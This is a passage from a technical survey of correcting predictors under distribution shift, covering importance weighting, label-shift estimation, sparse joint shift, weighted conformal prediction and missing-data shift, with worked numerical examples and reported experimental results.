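| 100 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
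| 200 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The figures are in hundredths of a square kilogram, so the differences are small. Full weighting did worse than no weighting at every sample size, as the theory predicts when the sample is small and the model's error is modest. In simulations with a misspecified model, unweighted regression was also competitive when labels were few and noisy, and stronger weighting became more useful as the noise fell.

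### Capped weights

Capping reduces any weight w(o) above a limit τ to τ. In the Gaussian example with d = 2, setting τ = 10 raises the effective sample size from 180 to about 1,500. However, the readings whose weights exceed the cap make up 44% of the target but get only 22% of the total weight after capping, so a misspecified model will fit them less well than it should.

The choice of cap matters. In the birth-weight test, Zhang and colleagues also tried capping the estimated weights at their 90th percentile, which reduced the excess error of full weighting by only about 2% with 200 births. Hou and Xia (2026), in *Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate Shift*, found that capping made the target error much more stable in a simulation with much less overlap, where the source and target were bell curves centred at −1 and 1. They use the capped fit to build a confidence set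 for the true function in the target, which lets an analyst test a proposed function without target labels.

The theory of capping is most complete for kernel ridge regression, which fits a flexible curve by minimising squared error plus a penalty on roughness. Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2023) showed that if the ratio has an upper limit, the unweighted version with a suitable penalty is *minimax optimal*, meaning that no other method has a substantially smaller worst-case error. If the ratio is unbounded but its average square is finite, a version with capped weights is optimal.

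Ma and colleagues also proved that plain empirical risk minimisation is suboptimal in this setting. This is compatible with Ge and colleagues' result, despite the title of their paper, because the two results concern different models. Ge and colleagues study models with a fixed number of parameters, all of which the data eventually determine. A flexible curve, by contrast, always needs some smoothing, and the amount that suits the source as a whole can be wrong for a sparsely sampled region where most target readings lie.

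Ma and colleagues assume that the learner knows the ratio. So do Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), whose analysis of weighted kernel ridge regression drops a restrictive condition on the kernel. Liu and colleagues do not assume that the ratio is known. Their method starts with the *relative* ratio, which compares the target with a mixture of both domains. If the mixture is equal, the relative ratio is 2w/(w + 1), which never exceeds 2 even when w is unbounded.

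They estimate the relative ratio, cap it, and convert it back into an ordinary weight. The cap is necessary because the conversion magnifies errors near the limit. A relative ratio of 1.990 converts to a weight of 199, and 1.995 converts to 399. The cap increases with the number of unlabelled readings.

Liu and colleagues prove that regression with these weights can converge almost as fast as it would with the true ratio, but it needs far more unlabelled readings than labelled examples. If all the moments of the ratio are finite, the number of unlabelled readings must grow as the square of the number of labelled examples for the least smooth relative ratios in their theory. Ignoring constants, that means a million unlabelled readings for 1,000 labelled examples. For smoother ratios, the exponent can fall to 1.5, which means about 32,000 readings. The analysis assumes that the kernel model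 can represent the true function and leaves open the misspecified case, where weights matter most.

### Weighting fewer features

Many of the features in a reading may be irrelevant to the action, but a shift in any of them changes the weights. In the earlier example, weighting for ten shifted features reduced the effective sample size from 10,000 to 820. If only two of those features affect the action, computing the weights from those two alone gives an effective sample size of about 6,100.

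Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, turn this idea into a method with three stages, each using separate data:

1. A neural network learns a short list of features, called a representation, from labelled source examples.
2. A classifier learns to tell source from target using only those features, and its odds supply the weights.
3. A second network learns to predict the label from the features, with the weights applied to its loss.

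In the main theorem, the rate at which the error bound shrinks depends on the number of learned features instead of the number of raw inputs. If there are 20 inputs and two learned features, and all the functions involved have one degree of smoothness, then, ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound shrinks in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the sample size when the learner weights and predicts from the features, and to the 22nd root when it uses the raw inputs. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as much data with the features and about four million times as much with the raw inputs.

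The theorem requires a *sufficient* representation, meaning that once the features are known, the rest of the input carries no further information about the label. Tasche's theorem uses the same condition to show when a reduced input preserves covariate shift. A network trained on source labels may not satisfy it. If ice is very rare in the source, the network can ignore the visual signs of ice with almost no increase in training error, and the right action for the same features will then be different in a colder target. Jiao and colleagues include this mismatch as an extra term in their more general bound, but weighting doesn't remove it.

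### A match without a ratio

Lang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Minimum Wasserstein distance estimator under covariate shift*, estimate an average over the target, such as the mean outcome, rather than train a predictor. They avoid estimating a ratio by choosing weights for the source examples that minimise the Wasserstein distance between the weighted source inputs and the target inputs. This distance reflects how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other.

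The solution assigns each target input's whole share of the weight to the nearest source example, so the estimate is the average label of these nearest neighbours. If five of 1,000 target inputs have the same nearest source example, that example's label gets 0.5% of the weight. The method doesn't require fitting a ratio or tuning anything. It returns an estimate even when the domains don't overlap, because every target input has a nearest neighbour, however far away, so users have to check those distances.

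Lang and colleagues also claim that the estimator can be more precise than the theoretical limit for standard methods. They give its variance as the variance of the outcome in the target divided by the number of target inputs, m. This can't be right in general, because the estimate is a weighted average of n noisy source labels, and if the noise has variance σ², no such average can have a variance below σ²/n. If the outcome is pure noise and there are ten target inputs for every source example, the formula gives σ²/(10n), a tenth of the minimum. The formula omits the variance that arises when target inputs share a neighbour and therefore share its noise.

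The simulations were unlikely to expose the problem because they used noise with a standard deviation of only 0.1. They do show that nearest-neighbour matching works well with nearly noise-free labels and only two inputs. It usually had a smaller error than importance weighting, including when the competing methods used a misspecified regression model. On rainfall records from Bangladesh with some values artificially removed, its average squared error was 2.66, compared with 3.07 for the best standard method and 3.98 for ignoring the shift. A version that added a regression model did no better than the standard methods.

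### Deep networks

Most of the theory above concerns models that can't fit every training label. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights may have little lasting effect on models that can fit them all. They trained networks on tasks such as telling cats from dogs and weighted the two classes very differently. The weights changed the networks' predictions early in training, but the effect faded as training continued.

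The shape of the usual loss explains why. Once a network classifies an example correctly, its loss is roughly exp(−m), where the margin m measures how confidently it does so. Multiplying the loss by a weight w gives exp(−(m − log w)), so the weight only shifts the margin by log w. For a weight of 100, the shift is 4.6, which matters when margins are around 5 but is negligible when they are in the hundreds. A network that separates the classes perfectly can reach such margins because increasing them all keeps reducing its loss. For linear classifiers, Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that reducing the loss in this way leads to the boundary with the widest margin, which doesn't depend on the example weights.

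Regression has a similar problem. If a network fits every label exactly, every squared error is zero, whatever its weight. Zhai and colleagues (2023) proved that, for linear models and very wide networks, weighted training then reaches the same solution as unweighted training, and that a small amount of regularisation makes little difference.

Anything that stops the margins from growing preserves some of the effect. Byrd and Lipton found that this was true of a penalty on large parameters and of batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, but not of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. They considered the remedy unsatisfactory because practitioners have no way to know how large a penalty produces the intended weighting. The objection also has less force when training stops before the network fits every label.

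Another response is to change the loss. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, showed that weights keep their effect if the loss falls as a power of the margin instead of exponentially. With a loss of 1/m², where m is the margin, an example with weight 100 needs ten times the margin of an example with weight 1 to have the same weighted loss, and this ratio stays the same as the margins grow.

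Ge and colleagues suggest that large models may not need weights. Such models can represent almost any rule, so they are close to well specified, and unweighted training is optimal for well-specified models. But their theorem requires a sample that is large relative to the number of parameters, so it doesn't cover a network with more parameters than examples. Such a network can fit every source label and still be wrong where source examples are sparse.

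Reweighting is also difficult in practice for high-dimensional inputs such as images, because estimating good weights requires good features, and learning those features through weighted training requires good weights. Fang and colleagues (2020) address this with *dynamic* importance weighting, which alternates between estimating the weights and training the network. Jiao and colleagues avoid the circularity by first learning the features without weights and then keeping them fixed.

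Experiments by Jiao and colleagues suggest that weights can still help neural networks. They compared their method with three variants: an unweighted predictor on the same learned features, a predictor on those features with weights from the raw inputs, and a weighted predictor that used the raw inputs throughout. Across six synthetic and real datasets, weighting in the learned features gave the highest mean accuracy in the target. The unweighted variant used the same features, so its lower accuracy suggests that the weights themselves helped. This doesn't contradict Byrd and Lipton's result, because the theory behind the method assumes that the network's output is bounded and that labels are never certain. These assumptions rule out the unlimited growth in margins that makes weights lose their effect.

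## Correcting for changed outcome frequencies when the sensor is stable

Weighting examples by the reading alone requires that a given reading support the same prediction in both domains. This condition usually fails when the learner predicts what the sensor responds to, such as a lesion in a patient, ice on a road or the concentration of a pollutant. The label is then the state itself, so the sensor model becomes p(o|a). If p(o|a) stays the same while some outcomes become more common, the change is a label shift, and the learner can often correct its predictions without target labels.

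### The same reading, a different prediction

The hospital scanner from the earlier example shows a bright spot for 90% of patients with a lesion and 10% of patients without one, so a spot multiplies the odds of a lesion by nine. If these rates stay the same while the share of patients with lesions rises from 20% to 50%, the odds before the scan rise from 1:4 to 1:1, and the probability that a patient with a spot has a lesion rises from 69% to 90%.

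Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002), give the general formula:

q(a|o) = w(a) p(a|o) / Σₐ′ w(a′) p(a′|o), where w(a) = q(a)/p(a)

The correction comes from writing p(o|a) by Bayes' rule in each domain and setting the two expressions equal. It requires only the new label frequencies and the probabilities that the source classifier already produces, not the sensor model. For a patient with a spot, the weights are 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for a lesion and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for no lesion. Multiplying the classifier's probabilities of 0.69 and 0.31 by these weights gives 1.73 and 0.19, so the corrected probability of a lesion is 1.73/(1.73 + 0.19), or 90%.

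The label has to be what the sensor responds to, which here is the road's condition rather than braking. In the icy-road example, the sensor reads "ice" in 65% of the moments when the driver brakes. If ice becomes more common and covers the road half of the time, that share rises to 82%. The distribution of readings given braking has therefore changed, even though the distribution of readings given the road's condition has stayed the same. The car maker can treat ice as the label, correct the probability of ice for each reading, and then apply the driver's rule to the result. This correction requires either source data that record the road's condition or known error rates for the sensor.

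### Expectation maximisation

The new frequencies are usually unknown. Saerens and colleagues estimate them from unlabelled target readings with expectation maximisation (EM), a general method for fitting models with missing data. Here the missing data are the target labels, and the method has four steps:

1. Start with the label frequencies of the source.
2. Use the formula above to compute the label probabilities of every target example under the current frequencies.
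3. Average these probabilities over the target examples and take the averages as the new frequencies.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the frequencies stop changing.

At the hospital where spots appear on half of the scans, the estimated frequency of lesions goes from 20% to 36%, 45%, 48% and 49%, and settles at 50%. No round of EM can lower the likelihood of the target readings. When p(o|a) is fixed, the log-likelihood is concave in the label frequencies, so every local maximum is also a global one. Saerens and colleagues' warning that EM can stop at a local maximum is therefore not a concern here.

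### Inverting the confusion matrix

The older method uses a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often a classifier predicts each label for examples of each true label. Buck and Gart used a version of the method in epidemiology in 1966. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) developed it independently and proved error bounds in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*.

Let â be the classifier's prediction. It depends on the true label only through the reading, so under label shift the classifier's error rates for each true label carry over to the target. This gives one equation for each predicted label:

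q(â) = Σₐ p(â, a) w(a)

Labelled source examples that the classifier didn't train on supply p(â, a), and the classifier's predictions on unlabelled target examples supply q(â). Suppose a classifier at the old hospital predicts a lesion whenever it finds a spot. The equations are then

0.18 w(lesion) + 0.08 w(none) = 0.50
0.02 w(lesion) + 0.72 w(none) = 0.50

The solution is 2.5 and 0.625, the weights used above. The learner can put them into the formula for q(a|o), or retrain the classifier with each source example weighted by w(a).

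The confusion-matrix method works even if the classifier is biased or badly calibrated, because its equations need only an invertible matrix. EM needs reasonably accurate probabilities, but it also uses more of the information in them. The ordinary confusion matrix counts a lesion predicted with 51% confidence the same as one predicted with 99%. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes both this "hard" matrix and a "soft" version that uses the predicted probabilities instead. In 2020, Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar reported that EM is hard to beat if the learner first recalibrates the classifier.

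Saerens and colleagues compared EM with matrix inversion on three medical datasets. They trained small neural networks on equal numbers of examples from two classes and tested them on data in which one class made up 20% of the examples.

| Dataset | Estimated frequency, EM | Estimated frequency, matrix | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, EM | Accuracy, matrix | Accuracy, true frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
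| Diabetes | 24.8% | 31.3% | 67.4% | 76.3% | 74.4% | 78.3% |
| Breast cancer | 18.0% | 26.2% | 91.3% | 92.0% | 92.1% | 92.6% |
| Liver disorders | 24.6% | 21.5% | 68.0% | 75.7% | 75.5% | 79.1% |

Both corrections recovered most of the accuracy that knowing the true frequencies would give, even when the estimates were several points off.

Correcting for a shift that hasn't happened slightly lowers accuracy. In a simulation with unchanged frequencies, EM reduced it from 87.0% to 86.9%. Saerens and colleagues therefore recommend first testing whether the new frequencies fit the target readings significantly better than the old ones. In ten repetitions, their test detected every change of ten points or more and never gave a false alarm. But the test assumes that the sensor is stable. If a scanner started to show more spots, the test would also give a significant result, and the correction would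 be wrong.

### Nearly singular matrices

With two labels, the estimated frequency of lesions is (s − f)/(h − f), where h is the share of patients with a lesion who have a spot, f is the share of patients without a lesion who have one, and s is the share of target scans with a spot. The denominator is the determinant of the matrix of error rates. If h equals f, spots give no information about lesions, the matrix is singular and no estimate exists. If h and f are close, the division magnifies errors in s, h and f.

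At a hospital where half of the patients have lesions, the scanner and a much worse one both show spots on half of the scans.

| | Good scanner | Poor scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Spots with a lesion (h) | 90% | 55% |
| Spots without a lesion (f) | 10% | 45% |
| Standard error of the estimate from 1,000 target scans | 2 points | 16 points |
| Estimate if the learner puts f one point too high | 49% | 44% |

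The standard errors assume that the learner knows h and f exactly. The hospital would need 64 times as many scans with the poor scanner to get the same precision.

For any number of labels, Lipton and colleagues proved that the squared error of the estimated weights is, with high probability, at most

(C/σ²) (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m)

where n is the number of labelled source examples, m the number of target examples, k the number of labels and C a constant. The number σ, the smallest singular value of the matrix of p(â, a), is zero if the matrix is singular. *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) remarks that σ seems to combine two separate difficulties, the number of labels and how distinct their input distributions are.

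A rare label also makes σ small, because even for a perfect classifier σ is only the frequency of the rarest label. Lipton and colleagues motivate their method with a pneumonia classifier whose training data contain 0.1% positive cases, so σ could be at most about 0.001. They advise collecting equal numbers of each label for training when possible, since the correction can restore the right frequencies later.

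If σ falls below a chosen threshold, the algorithm leaves all the weights at one. An analyst can also merge labels that the classifier confuses, or use soft predictions if the classifier never ranks some label first. Sampling noise can produce negative weights, which the algorithm sets to zero. With the good scanner, for example, a sample with spots on 8% of scans gives a lesion frequency of −2.5%. In a large sample, such a result is evidence against label shift, because no mixture of patients could produce spots on fewer than 10% of scans. Any share between 10% and 90% fits some mixture exactly, so it can't reveal that the label shift assumption is wrong.

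### Contexts with different changes

Label shift allows only one change in outcome frequencies for the whole target domain. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou relaxed this restriction in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*. In their motivating example, a company predicts which customers will leave. Two years later, more customers leave in some American states and fewer in others, but among customers in the same state who make the same decision, the other features have the same distribution as before.

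Let the *context*, c, be the features whose relation to the label may change, such as the customer's state, and let o be the remaining features. The assumption, called *sparse joint shift*, is that q(o|a,c) = p(o|a,c). The context and the label can change together in any way, but the readings that go with a given label in a given context stay the same. That common factor cancels from the importance weight:

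w(c, a) = [q(c)/p(c)] × [q(a|c)/p(a|c)]

The learner can estimate q(c) directly from unlabelled target data. The readings do not appear in the weight, but the learner needs them to estimate q(a|c). Tasche (2023) proved in *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification* that, assuming overlap, a shift is a sparse joint shift exactly when its weight depends only on the context and the label.

Within each context, this is ordinary label shift, and Tasche derives versions of the probability formula and the confusion matrix for each context. Each matrix has to be invertible. It won't be if the context already contains everything the features reveal about the label, because the readings then have the same distribution for every label.

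Choosing the context features is therefore a compromise. Tasche shows that if the assumption holds for one set of context features, it also holds for any larger set, so adding features makes the assumption safer. But each addition leaves fewer features to act as readings and fewer examples in each context. If every feature belongs to the context, any shift satisfies the assumption, and the data can't be used to identify anything about the target labels. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) lists the choice of features as an open problem when theory doesn't settle it.

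Chen, Zaharia and Zou search for the context automatically. For each candidate set of features, they fit weights that make the source inputs resemble the target inputs, and they keep the set that gives the best match. They tested this on records of COVID-19 tests, resampled so that the share of positive results rose from 40% to 80% among older people and from 40% to 50% among younger people. The search selected age as the context. The classifier's accuracy fell by 15.5 percentage points. Their method estimated a fall of 16.7 points, compared with 26.3 for a label-shift correction and 1.6 for a covariate-shift correction.

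The advantage was smaller on data with natural shifts. On employment records from different American states, two versions of the method estimated the change in accuracy with typical errors of 2.9 and 3.0 points, compared with 5.2 for both the older label shift and covariate shift corrections. On insurance records from different years, the two versions had errors of 1.7 and 2.2 points, compared with 2.1 for the label shift correction and 5.0 for the covariate shift correction.

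Tasche also gives a condition under which sparse joint shift and covariate shift either both hold or both fail. If the readings within each context have the same distribution in both domains and the matrices are invertible, a stable sensor implies that the label frequencies within each context haven't changed either. Tasche suggests assuming covariate shift in this case because it is easier to handle.

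### Continuous outcomes

Choi applies sparse joint shift to sensors that measure a continuous quantity. The outcome a could be the carbon monoxide concentration that an expensive reference instrument reports, the reading o the output of cheap sensors, and the context c the weather. An integral replaces the confusion matrix:

q(o|c) = ∫ p(o|a,c) q(a|c) da

Choi estimates the unknown q(a|c) by matching predicted readings to observed ones. The learner first uses labelled source data to estimate the outcome distribution and the sensor model in each context. It then forms candidate outcome distributions by multiplying the source distribution by a factor such as exp(βa) and rescaling. If the source distribution is Gaussian, this factor shifts the mean without changing the variance. The learner passes each candidate through the sensor model to predict a distribution of readings, and keeps the β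 that gives the observed target readings the highest likelihood.

The match identifies the outcome distribution only if the sensor model is *injective*, meaning that different candidate distributions never produce the same distribution of readings in a context. The model is not injective if the sensor reports the size of a quantity but not its sign, because outcomes centred on 1 and on −1 can then produce the same distribution of readings. With finitely many labels, the model is injective if the columns of the matrix are linearly independent.

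Injectivity determines the answer only if the sensor is stable, as Choi's Gaussian example from earlier shows. In the source, outcomes and sensor noise both have variance 1, and the average reading is 0. In the target, the average reading rises to 2.

If the sensor is stable, the whole rise in the readings comes from the outcomes, so the mean outcome is 2 and the best prediction moves from o/2 to o/2 + 1. Under covariate shift, the prediction stays at o/2 and the mean outcome is only 1, so the other half of the rise must come from the sensor, which now reads one unit too high. Assuming covariate shift therefore means assuming this particular sensor offset, one of many that fit the same readings.

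| Sensor offset in the target | Mean outcome | Best prediction from o | Prediction when o = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (stable sensor) | 2 | o/2 + 1 | 3 |
| 1 (covariate shift) | 1 | o/2 | 2 |
| 2 (outcomes unchanged) | 0 | o/2 − 1 | 1 |

### Weighted conformal prediction

For a continuous outcome, users often want an interval as well as a single prediction. *Split conformal prediction* fits a predictor on part of the labelled data and computes a score, such as the absolute error, for each example in the rest, called the calibration set. For 90% coverage, it sets a threshold that about 90% of the calibration scores don't exceed. The interval for a new input contains every outcome whose score doesn't exceed the threshold. If the new example comes from the same distribution as the calibration set, the interval contains the true outcome at least 90% of the time on average, however bad the predictor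 is.

Under a shift, the calibration scores can come from a different mixture of cases than the target. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates this with two groups, one of which has much smaller errors. If that group is more common in the source than in the target, the threshold is too low and the intervals are too short.

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) corrects this by giving each calibration score its importance weight. It also gives the new example its own weight and treats its unknown score as infinite. The threshold is the smallest value with at least 90% of the total weight at or below it. With the true weights, this guarantees at least 90% average coverage in the target. Only relative weights matter, as *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) points out, so the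 learner can ignore any constant factor in the weights.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, and created the shift by resampling. Ordinary intervals covered 82.2% of the target outcomes, and weighted intervals with the true weights covered 90.8%. Coverage varied more from trial to trial than it did without a shift, because weighting reduces the effective sample size.

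Because of the infinite score, the threshold is infinite whenever the new example carries more than 10% of the total weight, and the interval then contains every possible outcome. With 1,000 calibration examples whose weights average one, this happens when the new example's weight exceeds 111. For the previous section's two bell curves, whose means are two standard deviations apart, about 9% of target readings have weights that large.

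The same method works for label shift and sparse joint shift, with weights that depend on the outcome. The new example's weight therefore differs between candidate outcomes, so the exact set of outcomes may not be a single interval. Choi's experiments use a simpler rule that leaves out the new example's weight. With the true weights, leaving it out reduces coverage only slightly, unless one example has a large share of the total weight.

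Weights alone can restore coverage, but they don't move the centre of the interval. In the Gaussian example with a large calibration set, intervals that assume covariate shift are o/2 ± 1.16. If the sensor is stable instead, they cover only 59% of outcomes rather than 90%. The correct weights restore coverage by widening the intervals to o/2 ± 1.91. Correcting the prediction as well gives o/2 + 1 ± 1.16, which has 90% coverage at the original width.

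### Coverage lost through estimated weights

The guarantee requires the true weights. Lei and Candès showed in 2021 that estimated covariate weights lower the guaranteed coverage by at most the total variation distance between the true target distribution and the one that the estimated weights imply. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one event. Choi extends the bound to weights that depend on the outcome. The exact large-sample behaviour of coverage under estimated weights was an open problem in 2024. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) addresses it for covariate weights.

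Choi derives exact coverage for a Gaussian case with a known, stable sensor and unlimited calibration data, so any loss of coverage comes from estimating the target's outcome distribution. The outcome has variance 1, the sensor multiplies it by 0.25 and adds noise with variance 1, and there are 2,000 unlabelled target readings. Coverage falls from 90% to 89.86% if the learner estimates only the mean outcome, and to 83.86% if it also estimates the variance.

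The reason is again division by a small number. Outcomes contribute only 0.0625 of the 1.0625 variance in the readings. To find the outcome variance, the learner subtracts the noise variance and divides by 0.0625. With 2,000 readings, the typical error in the variance of the readings is about 3%, which becomes a 54% error in the outcome variance. Choi shows that for large samples the loss from estimating the mean is proportional to 1/(mκ), where κ is the sensor's signal-to-noise ratio, while estimating the variance adds a term proportional to 1/(mκ²).

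More labelled source data don't help much. When Choi increased the calibration set from 1,500 to 96,000 examples, coverage rose only from 83.59% to 83.84%. The loss is the same when the target is identical to the source, so an unnecessary correction can cause it too.

When there are several contexts, a learner can estimate a separate change in the mean outcome for each one, or a single change shared by all of them. Either way, it still uses the context when making predictions. With K equally informative contexts, separate estimates lose about K times as much coverage as a shared one, but a shared estimate is biased if the true changes differ. In Choi's example with 16 contexts, 2,000 target readings and an outcome variance of 1, separate estimates should be better once the standard deviation of the true changes exceeds about 0.19. This threshold comes from a large-sample approximation, and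 Choi's fuller coverage formulas give almost the same value.

### Choi's experiments

In the main synthetic test, the mean outcome moved from 0 to −1 in one context and from 0 to 1 in the other. The sensor model stayed the same, and Choi estimated it from the source data. The stable-sensor method covered 89.96% of outcomes, against a target of 90%. Covariate weighting produced intervals of the same average length but covered only 84.61%.

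Choi also compared the method with *pooled label adjustment*, which ignores context and corrects one overall distribution of outcomes. Its assumption also held in this test, because the sensor behaved identically in both contexts. The two methods had comparable coverage, but the intervals that used context were about 8% shorter, because knowing the context narrows down which outcomes could have produced a reading. Applying a single shared change to both contexts failed, as expected, because the true changes had opposite signs.

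The real data are 7,344 hourly records from an air-quality station with five cheap sensors and a reference instrument for carbon monoxide. Choi divided the weather into four contexts, splitting temperature at 20°C and relative humidity at 50%. For the *controlled* shift, Choi chose the source and target hours using only the carbon monoxide concentration and the context, which preserves the sensor model by construction. The other comparisons divided the records by date. A reference method set the width of its intervals using target labels, which the adaptation methods didn't have. Each cell gives coverage, followed by average interval length on a logarithmic scale.

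| Source and target | No correction | Covariate weights | Stable-sensor method | With target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled shift | 86.1%, 0.68 | 88.5%, 0.75 | 90.1%, 0.85 | – |
| Weekdays to weekends | 86.7%, 0.77 | 88.7%, 0.85 | 89.4%, 0.93 | 89.2%, 0.88 |
| Spring to autumn | 75.1%, 0.54 | 73.3%, 0.51 | 70.8%, 0.50 | 89.9%, 0.86 |
| One year to the next | 43.7%, 0.37 | 45.1%, 0.39 | 49.1%, 0.48 | 88.6%, 1.29 |

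Under the controlled shift, the stable-sensor method reached the intended coverage, but its intervals were 13% longer than those from covariate weighting. Across seasons and years, every method without target labels fell far short of the intended coverage. In the shift from spring to autumn, the stable-sensor correction did worse than no correction.

These failures show that at least one condition behind the correction didn't hold. Sensor drift, which the dataset's documentation reports, may have caused them, but Choi lists several other possible causes, including a poor model of the outcomes or sensors, too little overlap between the periods, and dependence between successive hours.

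The weather categories could also be responsible. Suppose a sensor's output rises with temperature, and "warm" hours are mostly just above 20°C in spring but closer to 28°C in September. The sensor would then give different readings for the same concentration in the same category, even if its response to concentration and temperature had not changed. Errors in the reference instrument can have a similar effect, because the cheap sensors respond to the true concentration, not the recorded one.

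The good coverage with target labels doesn't establish whether the sensors were stable, since recalibrating on target outcomes would restore coverage whatever the cause. A close match between predicted and observed readings wouldn't establish this either, as the Gaussian example shows. A more direct test would compare the cheap sensors' readings between the two periods at the same reference concentration, temperature and humidity. This dataset contains the measurements for that test, but a learner with no target labels could not run it.

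## Prediction when the sensor or the record-keeping changes

A new sensor can make a predictor less accurate because its readings contain less information about the state, or because the fitted function is wrong for the new readings. A correction can sometimes fix the function, but it can't restore the lost information.

### Attenuation

Suppose the state x has mean 0 and variance 1, the action equals x, and the reading o is x plus independent noise with variance v. The best straight line for predicting the action from the reading has slope

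Cov(o, a) / Var(o) = 1/(1 + v)

The best slope is 0.8 times the true slope when the noise variance is 0.25, and 0.5 times the true slope when it is 1. Statisticians call this reduction *attenuation*.

A line with slope b has a mean squared error of (1 − b)² + b²v:

| Slope | Error with noise variance 0.25 | Error with noise variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.50 |

If the noisier sensor replaces the better one and the slope stays at 0.8, the error rises from 0.20 to 0.68. Changing the slope to 0.5 reduces the error to 0.50, and the remaining increase of 0.30 is due to the information lost with the noisier sensor.

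The slope also needs to be refitted when the sensor improves. Switching from the noisy sensor to the good one lowers the error from 0.50 to 0.31 without refitting, and to 0.20 with it. Luijken and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated disease models. When the new measurement was more precise than the old one, the chance that the model ranked a patient with the disease above one without it rose from 0.66 to 0.75 on average, but the predicted risks were much too close to the average risk. When the noise was the same in both settings, the risks stayed well calibrated however large the noise was, so the miscalibration comes from the change in measurement.

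Importance weights based on the readings do not correct the slope. The variance of the readings is 1.25 in the source and 2 in the target, so weighting gives more influence to large readings. But if the states and the noise are Gaussian, the best source prediction is 0.8 times the reading at every reading, so the weighted fit has the same slope as the unweighted one. As with the deteriorated ice sensor, the weighted error estimate is also wrong, staying at 0.20 when the true target error is 0.68.

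A different correction works here. Independent noise leaves the covariance between reading and action at 1, and the variance of the readings, which can be estimated from unlabelled target data, is now 2, so the new slope is 1/2. This assumes that the variance of the states hasn't changed. If the sensor is unchanged and the states have a variance of 1.75, the readings also have a variance of 2, but the best slope is 0.875. Changing the slope from 0.8 to 0.5 would then raise the error from 0.23 to 0.50.

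### Blanks in medical records

An electronic medical record works like a sensor that measures a patient's history. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) describes a regional healthcare provider whose records marked only 40.5% of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19 as vaccinated. According to public health data, between 75.7% and 90.3% of adults in the region had received at least one dose. Many patients were probably vaccinated at pharmacies or stadiums that never informed the provider. If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the recorded rate would jump without any change in patients' health.

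*Missingness shift* is a change in which entries are missing, while the joint distribution of the true features and labels stays the same. Zhou and colleagues focus on records in which a missing entry looks like a zero, so "not vaccinated" and "not recorded" look the same. They assume that each feature goes missing at a fixed rate, regardless of the patient's condition or other features.

Suppose 80% of adults are vaccinated, and the risk of hospital admission is 2% for them and 10% for everyone else. The old form records half of the vaccinations and the new one records 90%.

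| Per 1,000 adults | Old form | New form |
|---|---|---|
| Marked as vaccinated | 400 | 720 |
| Risk if marked | 2% | 2% |
| Not marked | 600 | 280 |
| Risk if not marked | 4.7% | 7.7% |

The risk for unmarked patients rises because fewer of them are in fact vaccinated. The same record now goes with a different risk, so this is not covariate shift. It is not label shift either, because the share of patients admitted stays at 3.6% and the distribution of records among admitted patients changes.

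### Records that flag missing entries

The problem becomes easier if the record distinguishes "no" from "not asked". In the example, the risk is 2% for "yes", 10% for "no" and 3.6% for "not asked", whichever form the hospital uses. Zhou and colleagues prove that missingness shift is covariate shift when the input includes flags for missing values, if missingness is independent of the other features or depends only on features that are always recorded. The weighting methods then apply, and a correct model needs no adjustment where the domains overlap.

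If doctors order a blood test because a patient looks ill, a missing test suggests a healthier patient. A policy of testing everyone changes what a missing test means. *Prediction with Missing Data* (2026) describes a choice between predictions that use the pattern of missing entries and consistent predictions that do not depend on it. Using the pattern adds information, but a change in why entries are missing can cancel the gain. Such a change does not affect consistent predictions that do not depend on the pattern. The risk is greatest when developers fill gaps in the training data with measurements that doctors will not have when they use the model.

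*Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* (2025) examined this mismatch in a large simulation study and a clinical example. Many common combinations of missing-data methods for developing, validating and using a model gave biased or unnecessarily poor predictions. The study recommends first deciding how the model will handle missing values in use, then choosing matching methods for development and validation.

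Flags also allow *imputation*, which fills in missing values using a model trained on the recorded ones. *Distribution Shift in Missing Data Imputation* (Shannon, Liu and Reluga, 2026) shows that imputation can involve covariate shift within a single dataset. If older patients are more likely to lack a value, the imputation model trains mostly on younger patients but makes most of its predictions for older ones. Shannon and colleagues weight each recorded value by the odds that a value for a similar patient would be missing. In simulations, this reduced the root mean squared error by 3% on average.

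### Worse than guessing the mean

Without flags, a predictor trained on the source records can do worse than one that ignores the record entirely. Zhou and colleagues show this with two features, x₁ and x₂. In one version of their example, the features and the label follow

x₂ = −3x₁ + noise
a = 3x₁ + x₂ + noise

where x₁ and both independent noise terms have a variance of 1. The source records both features, so the best source predictor is 3x₁ + x₂. In the target, x₁ is always missing and appears as zero, so the predictor returns x₂ alone. Most of x₂ is the term −3x₁, which the missing 3x₁ would have cancelled.

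The mean squared error is 10, five times the error from always guessing the mean label. With other coefficients, this ratio can be arbitrarily large. The best target predictor, 0.1x₂, has an error of 1.9, only slightly better than guessing the mean.

### Identification without the missingness rates

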